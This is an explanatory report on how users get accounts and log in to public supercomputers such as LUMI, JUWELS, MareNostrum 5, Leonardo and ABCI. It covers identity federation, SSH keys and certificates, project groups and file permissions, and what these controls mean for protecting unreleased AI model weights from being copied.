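# How users log in to European and Japanese public supercomputers, and what that means for protecting AI model weights

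## What happens between applying for computing time and getting a command line?

A public supercomputer is a very large computer that governments fund and researchers from many institutions share. Researchers apply for time on it, log in over the internet, and start calculations by typing commands into a text window called the command line. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, had nearly 7,000 users and more than 3,000 projects by June 2025, according to its consortium (LUMI, 2025). Over half of the machine's computing had gone to AI.

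Some AI projects on these machines train language models for a country's own languages. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The same kind of login that a chemist uses to check on a simulation keeps outsiders away from those weights. In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to get into European centres.

### The parts of the machine

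A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of separate computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. Users first connect to a login node, which they share with other users. CSC, Finland's national computing centre, connects each user of its supercomputer Roihu to one of six login nodes. Login nodes are for light work. The Technical University of Darmstadt sets out the usual rules for its cluster in *Login nodes*. Users may prepare and submit jobs there, copy data in and out, debug, and try out a program for up to 30 minutes.

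The heavy work happens on compute nodes, which users normally reach only through the scheduler, a program that queues everybody's jobs and decides which runs where. Darmstadt and CSC both use Slurm. A user submits a request from the login node, stating how many nodes and how much memory the job needs and for how long, and then waits. The job may well start at night, when nobody is watching it.

Login nodes and compute nodes read and write files on a shared file system. LUMI has 117 petabytes of storage in total, according to EuroHPC JU, the European Union's joint body for buying and running supercomputers. The shared file system matters for protecting model weights because compute nodes regularly save checkpoints to it during training. Each checkpoint is a copy of the weights so far, and anyone who logs in under an account with permission to read it can copy it from a login node without running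 a job.

### Five steps of access

Centres use different forms and portals, but a new user nearly always goes through the same five steps, and somebody has to answer a question at each one.

1. Identity: who is this person? Usually the home university or institute answers, through its identity provider, a service that checks the user's login and vouches for them to others. If no institution can vouch for someone, the centre has to check for itself.
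2. Project: what is the computing time for, and who is on the team? The centre or a funding body reviews an application and grants an allocation of time. The principal investigator, the researcher who holds the allocation, decides who joins.
3. Account: under what username will this person work, and with whose files? The centre creates the account and attaches it to a project group, the set of accounts that share one allocation. In practice this is usually a Unix group, the operating system's ordinary way of opening the same files to several accounts.
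4. Credential: how will the centre know next week that the person connecting is the account's owner? The user creates a key or receives a password, and the centre records what it needs to check it.
5. Session: does this connection get in now, and what may it do? Software on the login node decides, afresh each time.

The first four steps involve people and paperwork and can take weeks. The fifth takes a second or two.

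Japan's ABCI 3.0 makes the sequence easy to see, because ABCI gives the roles explicit names. A "Responsible Person" submits an application with a research theme. The operator reviews it against the terms of use and, if it passes, creates a group. The group must buy at least 1,000 points, the currency in which ABCI charges for computing. The Responsible Person can then add ordinary users, or appoint administrators who can add users too. Each user registers a public key in the portal and can log in. ABCI forbids a company to share one account among several employees, which means that an account in the logs should correspond to one human being. (The reverse does not hold: somebody who works for two companies may have an account for each.)

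In Europe, the application often goes to EuroHPC JU, whose call for regular access has separate tracks for principal investigators from academia, industry and the public sector. Once a project exists, the host site handles adding people to it. Accounts on Spain's MareNostrum 5, for example, are personal, and only the project manager may request access for someone else, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *MareNostrum 5* guide.

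Centres do not always divide this process into five steps. LUMI's *Get Started* page lists four: getting an account (which covers identity and project), setting up a key pair, logging in, and moving data. Under the more detailed *MOGON Login* checklist from the university in Mainz (JGU), a new user asks the principal investigator for a place on a project, creates and uploads a key, installs a code app on a phone, emails the computing group, and finishes the phone setup with an administrator. That last step is unusual because it requires another person to take part after the user has created a credential but before the first session.

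### Who you are and what you may use

A user must pass two kinds of check to start a session. The identity and credential steps cover authentication, which establishes who the user is. Authorisation establishes what that person may use, and it depends on the project and the account.

Checking who a user is and checking what that user may do are easy to confuse, because a user who fails either check simply sees a refusal. CSC's guide illustrates the difference. A user who has logged in to Roihu can connect from the login node to a compute node only if that user has a job running there. Otherwise the connection fails with a message that the user has no active jobs on that node, even though the user's key is valid and the system has correctly identified the account. ABCI also has a financial restriction. When a group has spent all its points, its members cannot submit new jobs, although their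 identities have not changed.

The distinction matters for protecting weights because most login improvements since 2020 concern authentication. They make it harder for an impostor to pass as a project member, but they don't protect the weights from a real member, who is authorised to read the files. Authorisation doesn't stop an impostor who gets through either, because the impostor gains all of the victim's access.

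### Keys, passphrases, codes and certificates

Most users reach the command line through SSH (Secure Shell), a standard method for opening an encrypted session on a distant computer. LUMI and CSC also offer web interfaces. CSC's can open a command line on a login node, so rules about SSH don't cover every way to get one. Programs that run unattended use service accounts, for which CSC provides a separate interface.

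The simplest credential is a password, but the user has to send it to log in, and someone may intercept it. An SSH key pair avoids this by using two matching files, a private key that stays on the user's computer and a public key that goes to the centre. At login, the user's computer proves that it holds the private key without sending it. A registered key is a public key that the user enters in a web portal and the centre copies to its machines. TU Darmstadt's *Upload of and Login by ssh Public Key* (2025) recommends keys over passwords because a thief can capture a password with a keylogger or by intercepting the connection, but would need both the key files and a passphrase to log in with a key.

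That argument depends on the private key having a passphrase, which locks the key file so that a thief who copies it still cannot use it. LRZ, the supercomputing centre near Munich, forbids empty passphrases in its *ssh* policy and threatens to shut out anyone who uses one. But an SSH server cannot enforce this rule at login, because the user's own computer unlocks the key and the server cannot tell whether it had a passphrase.

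A second factor is another proof of identity in addition to the password or key, and the centre can check it itself. It is usually a one-time code, a short number that an app on the user's phone computes from a shared secret and the current time. Each code is valid for about 30 seconds. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) tells users not to install the app on the device they log in from, because an attacker who controls that device would get both the password and the code.

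The newest of these credentials is the SSH certificate, a public key that the centre has signed along with a username and an expiry time. On Roihu, users get a certificate by having their public key signed in CSC's web portal, and need a new one after 24 hours. If a key doesn't need a certificate and has no passphrase, someone who steals it can keep using it until the theft is noticed. The certificate shortens that to a day at most, unless the thief can also get into the portal.

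### The machines and their models

Eight machines come up repeatedly below. LUMI, JUPITER, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo belong to the EuroHPC fleet, and according to EuroHPC JU, all four are among the world's 20 fastest in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking. CSC expects to deploy LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, in the second half of 2027, with about ten times LUMI's AI capacity.

JUWELS, JUPITER's predecessor (heise online, *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*), had two modules, a Cluster from 2018 and a GPU-based Booster from 2020 (Jülich Supercomputing Centre, *JUWELS*). The centre shut down the Cluster on 5 November 2026 (Jülich Supercomputing Centre, *Farewell, JUWELS Cluster!*, 2026). The remaining module, the Booster, is the one relevant to AI. It has 3,744 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and in the summer of 2025 German researchers could apply to run AI projects on it, as well as on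 JUPITER (BayernKI, *Gauss Centre for Supercomputing offering online info event on AI project calls*, 2025).

For five of the machines, the operator or the model's developers have reported that a language model was built there. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) describes ALIA-40B, which covers Spanish, Spain's co-official languages and others, as a product of MareNostrum 5. Sapienza's *The Italian way to future chatbots* credits CINECA with providing Leonardo for Minerva 7B. CSCS, the Swiss national centre, trained Apertus 1.5 on Alps and released it in July with the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL (CSCS, 2026). In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics' *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* names ABCI 3.0 as the machine used, and RIKEN's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) names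 Fugaku. RIKEN still operates Fugaku and announced in May that it is designing a replacement for around 2030 (RIKEN, 2026).

| Machine | Operator | Country | Status in December 2026 | Language model trained there, or other AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | CSC, for the LUMI consortium | Finland | Running; 11th in the TOP500 | Over half of computing used for AI (June 2025) |
| JUWELS | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Germany | Cluster module shut down on 5 November 2026 | Booster module open to AI projects in 2025 |
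| JUPITER | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Germany | Running; 5th | Language-model training among its intended uses |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Spain | Running; 18th (GPU partition) | ALIA-40B |
| Leonardo | CINECA | Italy | Running; 13th | Minerva 7B |
| Alps | CSCS | Switzerland | Running | Apertus 1.5 |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | Japan | Running | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B |
| Fugaku | RIKEN | Japan | Running; successor due around 2030 | Fugaku-LLM |

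### Why weights make a login worth more

Training a model takes far more computing than copying its weights. Barcelona Supercomputing Center used between 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs at a time to train ALIA-40B, according to its *ALIA 40b*. The next Italian model has an award of 7 million node hours on Leonardo over twelve months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2*, which equals about 800 nodes running continuously for a year. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the Swiss centre used more than 10 million GPU hours on Apertus and related models.

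A trained model is a folder of files. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, lists files that anyone can download. The model's 40 billion weights, at the usual two bytes each, come to 80 gigabytes, which would take about eleven minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Most research data is not like this. The output of a climate simulation may have cost just as much computing, but it is of use mainly to other climate scientists, who would probably have received it if they had asked. Weights are useful at once to anybody with the hardware to run them, and the thief needs no understanding of how the developers made them. (Confidential data such as patient records is another matter. Arrhenius, Sweden's EuroHPC machine, has a separate partition and separate storage for sensitive data.)

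Apertus, ALIA-40B and LLM-jp-4 all have open licences, and nobody needs to steal a model that is free to download. I think this removes a good part of the problem for the models in the table, but not all of it.

The objection does not apply to weights that have not yet been released. When the National Institute of Informatics published its two LLM-jp-4 models, it was already developing one with 332 billion parameters, for release by the end of March 2027. The weights of such a model are private until its release. The objection also does not apply to models that their owners never intend to publish. EuroHPC JU has an industry track and ABCI gives accounts to companies, and a company that trains a model on a public machine may want to sell access to the model. It is hard to tell from outside how many such models are stored on these file systems.

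## Who vouches for a user's identity in Europe?

For most researchers, the university or institute that employs them vouches for their identity. CSC cannot meet thousands of LUMI users in person, and a university has usually checked their identities already. *eID assurance model suitability assessment* (van Dijk, Kuba and colleagues, 2025) points out that personnel departments in the EU have to check new employees against a national identity document. Supercomputing centres rely on that check through an identity federation, an agreement under which services accept logins checked by one another's identity providers.

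### What happens in a federated login

LUMI's project portal stores no user passwords. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, has written a guide to logging in for its own staff, and the steps are much the same for university users.

1. The user clicks the sign-in button, types the name of the home institution into a search box and selects it.
2. The browser moves to the institution's own login page. The user enters a password there, and a second factor if the institution asks for one.
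3. The institution's identity provider checks the login and sends the browser back with a signed statement about the user.
4. The service verifies the signature, reads the statement and decides whether to let the user in.

Only the institution sees the password. The statement consists of attributes, which are short facts about the user. Puhuri's *Requirements for IdPs integrated through eduGAIN* asks for a name, an email address, an identifier, the home organisation and the user's affiliation with it (such as staff or student). The signature lets the service detect a forged or altered statement.

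To verify signatures, a service needs a trustworthy list of identity providers and their public keys. National federations keep these lists and set rules for their members. Examples are SWAMID in Sweden, WAYF in Denmark, Haka in Finland and DFN-AAI in Germany. eduGAIN connects the national federations, so a service in Finland can accept a login from a university in Belgium. It covers more than 6,000 identity providers and 27 million users, according to GÉANT, the organisation behind Europe's research network.

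eduGAIN leaves each institution to decide which attributes it sends. Many British universities send only an opaque identifier, or nothing consistent, according to MyAccessID UK's *FAQ*. A centre can't do much with a string of characters and no name.

### MyAccessID and Puhuri

GÉANT runs MyAccessID, an identity proxy that stands between many identity providers and many computing centres. It acts as a single service for universities and a single identity provider for centres, so neither has to make arrangements with hundreds of others. MyAccessID requires a minimum set of attributes and gives each user one lasting identifier that is the same across every connected service. LUMI and the British AI supercomputers Isambard-AI and Dawn use it.

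The identifier belongs to a login, however, and MyAccessID can't detect by itself that two logins belong to the same person. According to *Getting Access to LUMI*, a set of Belgian course notes from March 2026, someone who registers through a university and later signs in another way becomes a second user, unknown to the project system, and gets "all kinds of strange error messages". The user can fix this by linking the second login to the existing identity on the MyAccessID profile page.

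MyAccessID establishes who a user is, and the centres decide what that user may use. For LUMI, a second system called Puhuri, which the Nordic countries developed together, carries most of the information about what each user may use. Eleven countries share LUMI with EuroHPC JU, and each country awards its own share of the computing time. Puhuri passes the resulting projects, members and allocations to CSC in a common format.

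### From an invitation to a username

A researcher at a Belgian university who joins a project on Belgium's share goes through both systems. The details below come from the Belgian notes, a walkthrough by ENCCS (Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing), and *LUMI Integration to Puhuri* (Adomeit, Engström and colleagues, 2021), which describes what happens behind the portal.

1. One of Belgium's two resource allocators, the bodies that manage its share, has created the project. The researcher receives an email that names the inviter and the project and contains a link with an expiry date.
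2. The link opens the Puhuri portal, which offers "Sign in with MyAccessID". The researcher picks the university and logs in on the university's page.
3. Back at MyAccessID, the researcher accepts the acceptable use policy and LUMI's terms of use, which require an institutional email address. MyAccessID creates the lasting identifier.
4. The researcher uploads a public SSH key to the MyAccessID profile.
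5. A scheduled script at CSC fetches the new member's record from Puhuri. The record holds the name, email address, home organisation, affiliations, public keys and the MyAccessID identifier.
6. CSC's identity management system creates a local account and sends a welcome email with the username. It also copies the account to a directory that LUMI reads.
7. A second script reports the username back to Puhuri, so that the national portals can display it.

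The key takes one to two hours to reach the machine, and the emails may take a few hours. The researcher can then open an SSH session. CSC has relied on the university to confirm who the researcher is and on the project to confirm that they should have access, and no one at CSC has checked a passport.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland manages its own share through MyCSC, CSC's customer portal, instead of Puhuri. Users join a project and register their key there, and they identify themselves through Haka or with a CSC account. Finnish project numbers start with 462 and most others with 465, so the number shows which system a project came from.

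One person can end up with two accounts on LUMI because it uses two systems. A Finnish user who joins a Puhuri project has to use the same email address in both systems and link their MyCSC account to MyAccessID, or a second LUMI account appears. The Belgian notes call such duplicates "an unfortunate consequence of decisions made very early in the LUMI project". They inconvenience the user and pose a small security risk, since an administrator who closes one account when the user leaves may not know about the other.

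Sweden kept its national portal, SUPR, and connected it to Puhuri. Swedish researchers already used SUPR for their projects on national machines, and Adomeit and colleagues expected most LUMI users to have national projects too. A user logs in to SUPR through SWAMID and then links a MyAccessID identity to the SUPR account. A script regularly compares each LUMI project in SUPR with its copy in Puhuri and corrects any differences in members and allocations. In 2021 SUPR also accepted an email address and password from people without a SWAMID login, and it required a second factor only from staff and from principal investigators with sensitive data. Today Swedes can also use an electronic identity such as BankID, which they first verify with a service called eduID, according to C3SE's *Create a SUPR account*.

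### How good is the university's word?

A university may know its professors much better than its summer visitors, but their logins look the same. Research federations have therefore agreed on ways for an institution to declare how much a service should trust a login. These are simpler than the government frameworks, which the federations often considered too complex for research and education. Three of these declarations are relevant here.

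REFEDS (2023), the group in which the federations agree on common standards, describes its Assurance Framework as a way to communicate degrees of confidence in an account. An institution uses it to state how it verified a person's identity before issuing the account, how current its record of their affiliation is, and whether it ever gives an old identifier to someone new. If a university reassigned a former member's identifier to a newcomer with the same name, the newcomer could inherit the former member's projects on a supercomputer.

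An identity provider sends the REFEDS MFA profile with a single login to declare that the user has just passed at least two different kinds of check, such as a password and a hardware key. Under Sirtfi, an organisation commits to keeping logs, maintaining a security contact and helping others with incidents that involve its users. Institutions make all three declarations about themselves, so a careless institution can make them too.

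LUMI's organisers wanted the first of these from every university. Puhuri's rules require identity checks at the framework's medium or high level and identifiers that are never reused. WAYF, Denmark's federation, announced in *Accessing LUMI will require secure identities from institutions* that LUMI would block accounts without these declarations from 1 March 2023. A university could check only the few people who needed LUMI and mark their records, instead of vetting everybody again. It can also still have guest accounts, because it can declare a medium level for its employees and nothing for its visitors.

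The rule probably never took full effect. GÉANT first planned it for 2022. Puhuri's later timetable had the same cut-off as WAYF's, after which users below the required level would need external identity verification. But Puhuri's requirements page still lists the assurance attribute as one that "will become mandatory". Van Dijk and colleagues found in 2025 that few identity providers send it. Many university identity systems are older than the framework and don't store the information. Most of the researchers behind these logins have been through a proper check, but a centre that receives no declaration can't know that, so it must either trust the login or arrange its own check.

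According to van Dijk and colleagues, export control rules limit EuroHPC's machines to scientists from certain countries. A university email address doesn't establish nationality, so EuroHPC has a particular reason to want stronger proof of identity.

### The EuroHPC Federation Platform

EuroHPC JU opened its Federation Platform on 15 April 2026 as a single entrance to its supercomputers. According to *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (EFP)* (Lanzanova, 2026), staff had until then copied each approved project by hand to every machine it would use, and users had registered separately at each centre. Users now register once through MyAccessID, and the platform sends approved projects to the centres automatically.

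The platform also asks for more proof of identity. *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (and link with EOSC AAI)* (Öster, 2025) describes a design in which users prove who they are with a biometric passport or a national electronic identity, and need a second factor for every interaction. If the user's institution hasn't asked for the second factor, the platform does. The passport check, at least, is in use, since the Czech centre IT4Innovations tells users in *EFP Account* that they must verify their MyAccessID identity with a passport. It is less clear how far the second factor has been rolled out, because GÉANT still describes both multi-factor authentication and identity verification in MyAccessID as "currently in pilot".

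So LUMI now admits people under more than one standard, depending on who awarded the computing time.

| Who awarded the time | Where the project is managed | How the user proves identity | What opens an SSH session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium and five other countries | A Puhuri portal | Home institution, through MyAccessID | Key registered in MyAccessID |
| Finland | MyCSC | Haka or a CSC account | Key registered in MyCSC |
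| Sweden | SUPR, which passes data to Puhuri | SUPR login and a linked MyAccessID identity | Key registered in MyAccessID |
| EuroHPC JU, since 15 April 2026 | Federation Platform | MyAccessID and a passport or national electronic identity | Short-lived certificate |

The passport check would also be useful for the older routes, but it is currently unavailable to people who register for a Puhuri project, according to a draft of LUMI's access guide.

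People without a university login have had the most difficulty. Adomeit and colleagues called a solution for industry users "of high importance" in 2021, and MyAccessID's British operators still had none in December 2025. The Federation Platform is designed to admit these people, through national electronic identities among other means, but those identities don't cover everyone. Over 90% of people in the Netherlands have one, compared with about 22% in Germany, and in the summer of 2025 Ireland, Iceland and Hungary weren't connected to the EU network that lets one country accept another's. Some centres avoid the problem by checking people themselves. CINECA, which runs Leonardo, has users upload an identity document to its own portal, according to its *Users and Accounts* guide.

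The platform definitely reaches at least two machines, LUMI and Karolina. EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026) mentions "multiple" systems without naming any, but LUMI's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* adds LUMI's name to the same text, and IT4Innovations offers the platform as a way to access its machine, Karolina. The physicists Boccali and Girone, in *Report on the meeting with the EuroHPC Federation Platform, and perspectives*, had expected the first release to include all nine systems then online, and in December 2025 the developers were promising "most" of them. The release covered only new projects, and yearly releases are due until the end of 2029.

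Boccali and Girone also note that the platform has no strong mandate to impose rules on centres, which more releases won't change. Each centre controls its own machine and negotiates details such as how long a credential lasts, so a common login system doesn't give every machine the same access controls.

### What happens when somebody leaves

The best security argument for federation is that it makes it easier to end access when people change jobs. Once a university closes a person's account, they can't log in again to any service that relies on the university's login. With separate local accounts, someone would have to tell each centre about the departure, and nobody may think to tell a supercomputing centre in another country. A passport doesn't solve this problem because it stays valid when its holder changes employer.

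The drawback is that each centre depends on the security of every institution whose logins it accepts. An intruder who takes over a researcher's university account can get into any service that accepts that login. On LUMI, this includes the web interface, which opens a command line on a login node without an SSH key, and the profile page where users register their SSH keys. A single login also now gives access to more services. Since October 2026, users have been able to move between the Federation Platform and the EOSC EU Node, the EU's portal for research data and services, without logging in again.

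A second factor at the university helps a good deal against a stolen password, and van Dijk and colleagues report that most institutions now require one. It helps much less if intruders control the university's identity provider. They could then sign statements about any of the university's users, including a false statement that the user had passed the second factor, and the centre would see a valid signature. A centre that notices misuse can block the account at once, but it has to ask the home institution or MyAccessID to find out what happened.

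Federation still looks like the better choice for handling everyday staff turnover, because departures are routine and a takeover of an identity provider should be rare. A project with valuable unreleased weights would lose more in a takeover, so it has more reason to want a check that the centre runs itself.

SSH also leaves a large gap in the advantage with leavers. Adomeit and colleagues describe two ways of checking an SSH login to LUMI. In one, which CSC was still investigating in 2021, the user opens a link in a browser and logs in at the home institution, and CSC matches the MyAccessID identifier to a local account before the session starts. In the other, LUMI checks the user's SSH key against its stored copy and looks up the account and project in CSC's directory, without involving the university. LUMI's *Logging in (with an SSH client)* still describes a login with a key and its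 passphrase.

If a researcher leaves the Belgian university at the end of March, the web login stops working on 1 April, but the SSH key still works and the researcher can still access the project's checkpoints. That access ends when the principal investigator removes the researcher from the project, the project itself ends, or CSC disables the account for some other reason. LUMI also closes accounts after several months of inactivity, but this doesn't affect someone who keeps logging in. The record that CSC fetched from Puhuri in 2021 included a field for whether an account was active, but the field was marked "for future use".

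Part of the difficulty is technical. Most academic logins use a standard called SAML, which normally lets a service learn about a user only while that user is logging in. Government identities use the same standard, so according to Van Dijk and colleagues, a service can't withdraw access during a long computation if the user's information changes at the source. It has to wait for the next login.

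A centre can still query the user's home identity provider at every SSH login to confirm that the account exists. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's proxy does this, according to HIFIS's *Using 2FA and securely managed SSH key to access resources*. The Federation Platform gets a similar effect with short-lived certificates, which a user can renew only by logging in through the federation again. Someone who leaves their institution then loses SSH access when their last certificate expires, unless an older registered key still opens the same account.

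## How does project membership decide which files a user can reach?

After login, the files a user can read depend almost entirely on which projects the account belongs to. When a centre sets up an approved project, it gives the project's Unix group a compute budget and shared directories, and anyone who joins can use both at once.

Getting access to a project's shared files can take little work. For a course on using the JUWELS Booster for AI, Strube and Benassou (2024, *Accessing the machines, intro*) had participants join a project called training2402 in JuDoor, Jülich's web portal for accounts and projects, and sign the usage agreements. Each participant then made a folder inside the project's shared directory. Their job requests also named the project so that the scheduler could charge its budget.

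### Who can add a member

At LUMI, JUWELS, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo, the leader of a project chooses its members, much as ABCI's Responsible Person does. The centre is poorly placed to choose them because it doesn't know who is on the team. The *Data handling and storage policy* of Sigma2, Norway's national centre, gives the project leader "sole discretion" over who is a member, and therefore over who can reach the project's files.

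The centres differ more in what they do once the leader has chosen whom to admit. At Jülich, the newcomer starts by entering the project's ID in JuDoor. The principal investigator then accepts, and the newcomer signs a usage agreement, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Join a project on the DEEP system*, a guide to a prototype machine that uses the same portal. Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *JuDoor Login* page accepts either a local password or an email confirmation. The email confirmation proves only that the person can read mail sent to that address.

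On Leonardo, a principal investigator can add any registered user to a project by entering their username on the project's page. CINECA seems to check identity documents only once per person, before creating an account, so someone who already has an account can join a second project with only the investigator's approval.

| Machine | Who adds a member | What the centre checks | What members share by default |
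|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | Project leader or resource allocator | Nothing further on most routes; a passport or national electronic identity for EuroHPC JU projects | Everything in the project's directories |
| JUWELS | Principal investigator, after the user asks | Local password or email address, and a signed agreement | A project directory, in which members make personal or shared folders |
| MareNostrum 5 | The centre, when the project manager asks | The project manager's request | A group directory, which the project manager decides how to share |
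| Leonardo | Principal investigator | Identity document, before creating the account | Storage areas belonging to the project |

Where a centre lets project leaders invite members, an intruder who takes over a leader's login can invite an accomplice, and the centre will see an ordinary invitation. CINECA's document check would make this harder, at least if the accomplice had no account yet. CSCS also lets deputy investigators invite members, so a project can add people while its leader is away, but this gives an intruder more logins to target. BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, allows only one Project Lead per project.

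### What members share

LUMI keeps each user's home directory private, but all members of a project can access everything in the project's directories unless someone changes the settings. LUMI recommends storing checkpoints in one of these shared directories, called scratch. According to LUMI's *Overview* of its storage, scratch holds 50 terabytes per project by default, enough for about 600 copies of a model the size of ALIA-40B, and projects can request more.

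Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) gives each user a separate directory within the group's scratch space. BSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written partly for the previous MareNostrum, lists scratch as open only to the individual user. A checkpoint saved there should therefore be private until its owner shares it.

Users outside a project can't read its files, but any LUMI user can look up other users' names and project numbers, and can see each job's name and the directory its owner submitted it from. LUMI advises people to choose job and directory names carefully. If someone named a large job after an unreleased model, several thousand people could tell which account can read the weights. LUMI's system administrators can read all files, regardless of permission settings.

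### Forty people and one directory

Unix represents permissions as three digits, for a file's owner, its group and everyone else, in that order. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. On a directory, read permission lets a user list the file names, write permission lets them add, rename or delete files, and execute permission lets them reach what is inside. For a directory, 7 therefore allows all of these, 5 lets a user list and enter it but not add, rename or delete files, and 0 allows nothing.

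Suppose a project has 40 members, and the engineer who runs the training owns the checkpoint directory. Members of the files' group can read the files inside. The table also shows what happens if the centre creates a separate group of five, including the engineer, and the engineer assigns the directory to it.

| Mode | Directory's group | Who can read the checkpoints | Who can add or delete them |
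|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Whole project | All 40 | The engineer |
| 770 | Whole project | All 40 | All 40 |
| 700 | Whole project | The engineer | The engineer |
| 750 | Separate group | 5 | The engineer |
| 770 | Separate group | 5 | All 5 |

Mode 750 is no better than 770 against theft, because both let every member read the files, which is all a thief needs. It is better against accidents and sabotage, since under 770 any member can delete or replace a checkpoint. Mode 700 keeps the other 39 members out, but then nobody else can restart the training while the engineer is on holiday. BSC's procedure for this is that support staff open an absent user's folder if the person responsible for the group authorises it.

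CSC's *How do the project and scratch file permissions work?* gives 2770 as the normal directory mode on CSC's own machines. The leading 2 makes new files take the directory's group instead of the user's personal one. In CSC's example, a user creates a folder without that setting and puts a file in it. The file ends up in the user's personal group, so colleagues can't read it, but the mistake doesn't expose the file to anyone else.

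Giving permissions to "everyone else" is a dangerous mistake, because on LUMI it may open a file to every user of the machine. But a reader also needs permission to pass through every directory above the file, as TU Dresden's *Sharing Data* explains. If the project's top directory is closed to outsiders, they cannot reach a checkpoint inside it, even if the checkpoint's own permissions let everyone read it.

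The same rule makes the separate group effective. The other 35 members can no longer pass through the checkpoint directory, so they lose access even to old files in it that still belong to the whole project's group. But this protects the weights only while they stay in that directory. If one of the five copies a checkpoint into the project's shared folder, the copy normally takes that folder's group, and all 40 members can read it again.

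The three digits may also not fully show who can reach a file, because many file systems support access control lists, which grant permissions to further named users or groups. *How do I share files with members of another project?*, from the German climate computing centre DKRZ, shows a member opening a directory to a whole second project with one command. For group directories on a cluster in Augsburg, LRZ's *Parallel File System (GPFS)* calls part of the ordinary permission display "completely meaningless", because the lists decide access there. A project has to check both the digits and the lists to know who can read its weights.

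### Getting a group of five

None of the four centres seems to let project leaders create a smaller group within a project on their own. BSC comes closest, since its support staff can add users to a secondary group if that group's leader approves, but the case it describes involves a group that already exists. CINECA's account guide describes only investigators and collaborators, and no group smaller than a project.

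On LUMI and Leonardo, the five would probably need their own project. Jülich offers a convenient option, the data project, which provides storage but no computing time. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Data projects*, researchers can apply at any time, the centre aims to finish its technical review within two weeks, and projects last a year and can be renewed.

At Forschungszentrum Jülich, the ERA-Interim weather data are stored in the directory of a project called SIMLAB-CLIMATE, and anyone who wants to read them has to join that project, according to *New usage model on JSC supercomputers*. This keeps non-members out, but it also gives full membership to people who wanted only one dataset. LRZ likewise suggests adding outsiders to a project to share a work folder with them.

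Under the *Project Structure* of GWDG, the university computing centre in Göttingen, a project can contain sub-projects with their own Unix groups, and each person gets a different username for each project. In December 2018, Jülich instead gave each person one account for all projects. A single account is easier to use, but an intruder who gets into it can read the files of every project its owner has joined.

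### Leaving

A researcher can lose the right to a project's files in several ways, and the centre doesn't necessarily hear about any of them except the end of the project. On LUMI, the consequences for an ordinary member with a registered key are roughly these:

| Event | Account and key | Group membership | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment contract ends | Still work | Continues until someone removes the member | Stay in the project's directories |
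| Home institution closes the identity | Web login fails; the key still works | Continues until someone removes the member | Stay in the project's directories |
| Project expires | Still work for 90 days, then only if the user has another active project | Still gives access for 90 days | LUMI deletes them after 90 days |

At Jülich, Barcelona and CINECA, closing a user's university account may not affect their access, because users there can log in with credentials that the centre issued. CINECA asks people to update their affiliation when they change jobs, but someone who wants to keep access has a reason not to. TU Dresden's *User Management for Project Leaders* makes project leaders responsible for removing people who leave and for inspecting and storing their data.

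Removing someone from a project ends their access to its files but not necessarily their login. Someone who also belongs to a second project keeps their account and key but can't enter the first project's directory, even to reach files they created. A session already open may keep the old membership until it ends, so a centre that suspects theft also needs to close the person's sessions and stop their jobs.

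Some centres have their own ways of detecting that a user has left their institution. EIDF, a data facility in Edinburgh, asks users to verify their email address every year and may remove the accounts of those who don't respond. This takes little effort and should catch most people whose university mailbox has closed, though it may take a year. Under draft rules at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, the right to use the cluster ends when the user's university account expires or the user becomes an alumnus, and the cluster account and its files are deleted six months later. A university can do this easily for its own cluster because it runs both systems.

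The end of a project is easier to detect, but centres deliberately leave members some time to retrieve their data. LUMI emails every member the day before a project ends, according to *Answers to frequent user complaints*, and the principal investigator can ask the national allocator for an extension. Under TU Dresden's *Terms of Use*, logins last another 30 days after the project ends. CINECA usually keeps a project's data for six months, and BSC's policy allows archived data to stay for up to a year. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Switching to the deepext project*, an expired project usually disappears from JuDoor "after a while", and its members then lose access to the DEEP prototype.

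These periods are reasonable for most data, because LUMI has no backups and closing the directories on the last day could destroy years of work. But they also let 40 people copy unreleased weights for three months after the last job has run, when the team may have stopped paying attention. A careful project would move its weights elsewhere and delete them from LUMI before the end date.

### What a project group cannot express

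Project membership establishes that a person belongs to a team, but protecting weights depends on which files that person needs and for what purpose. In the 40-person project, the people who clean the training text don't need the weights, and the people who test the model need to run it but not to copy it. Unix permissions can deny the first group the access that the engineers have, but they can't let testers run the model without also letting them copy it, because a job runs under the user's own account and has to read the weights to load them.

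One solution is to let users query the model through a server. Jülich already runs one called Blablador, which Strube and Benassou introduce in their course. Users create a token and send requests to the server without needing access to the model's files. The testers in the example could do the same, so only the engineers and the server's service account would need permission to read the weights.

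There is still a good case for the simple model as the default. LUMI's staff couldn't decide file by file what each user needs. Project leaders know their teams, and a single decision per person lets a colleague take over a failed training run at night. Finer permissions also break easily. CSC warns that many tools and installation scripts change them, and the Augsburg guide tells users not to try to repair them.

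A team with valuable weights can keep its code and data in the ordinary project group and apply for a second, small project for the checkpoints. This requires another application and a second member list to maintain, and it is inconvenient whenever one of the other 35 has a good reason to use the model. Any of the five could still take a copy.

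## How do registered SSH keys and shared login nodes work on LUMI, JUWELS and MareNostrum 5?

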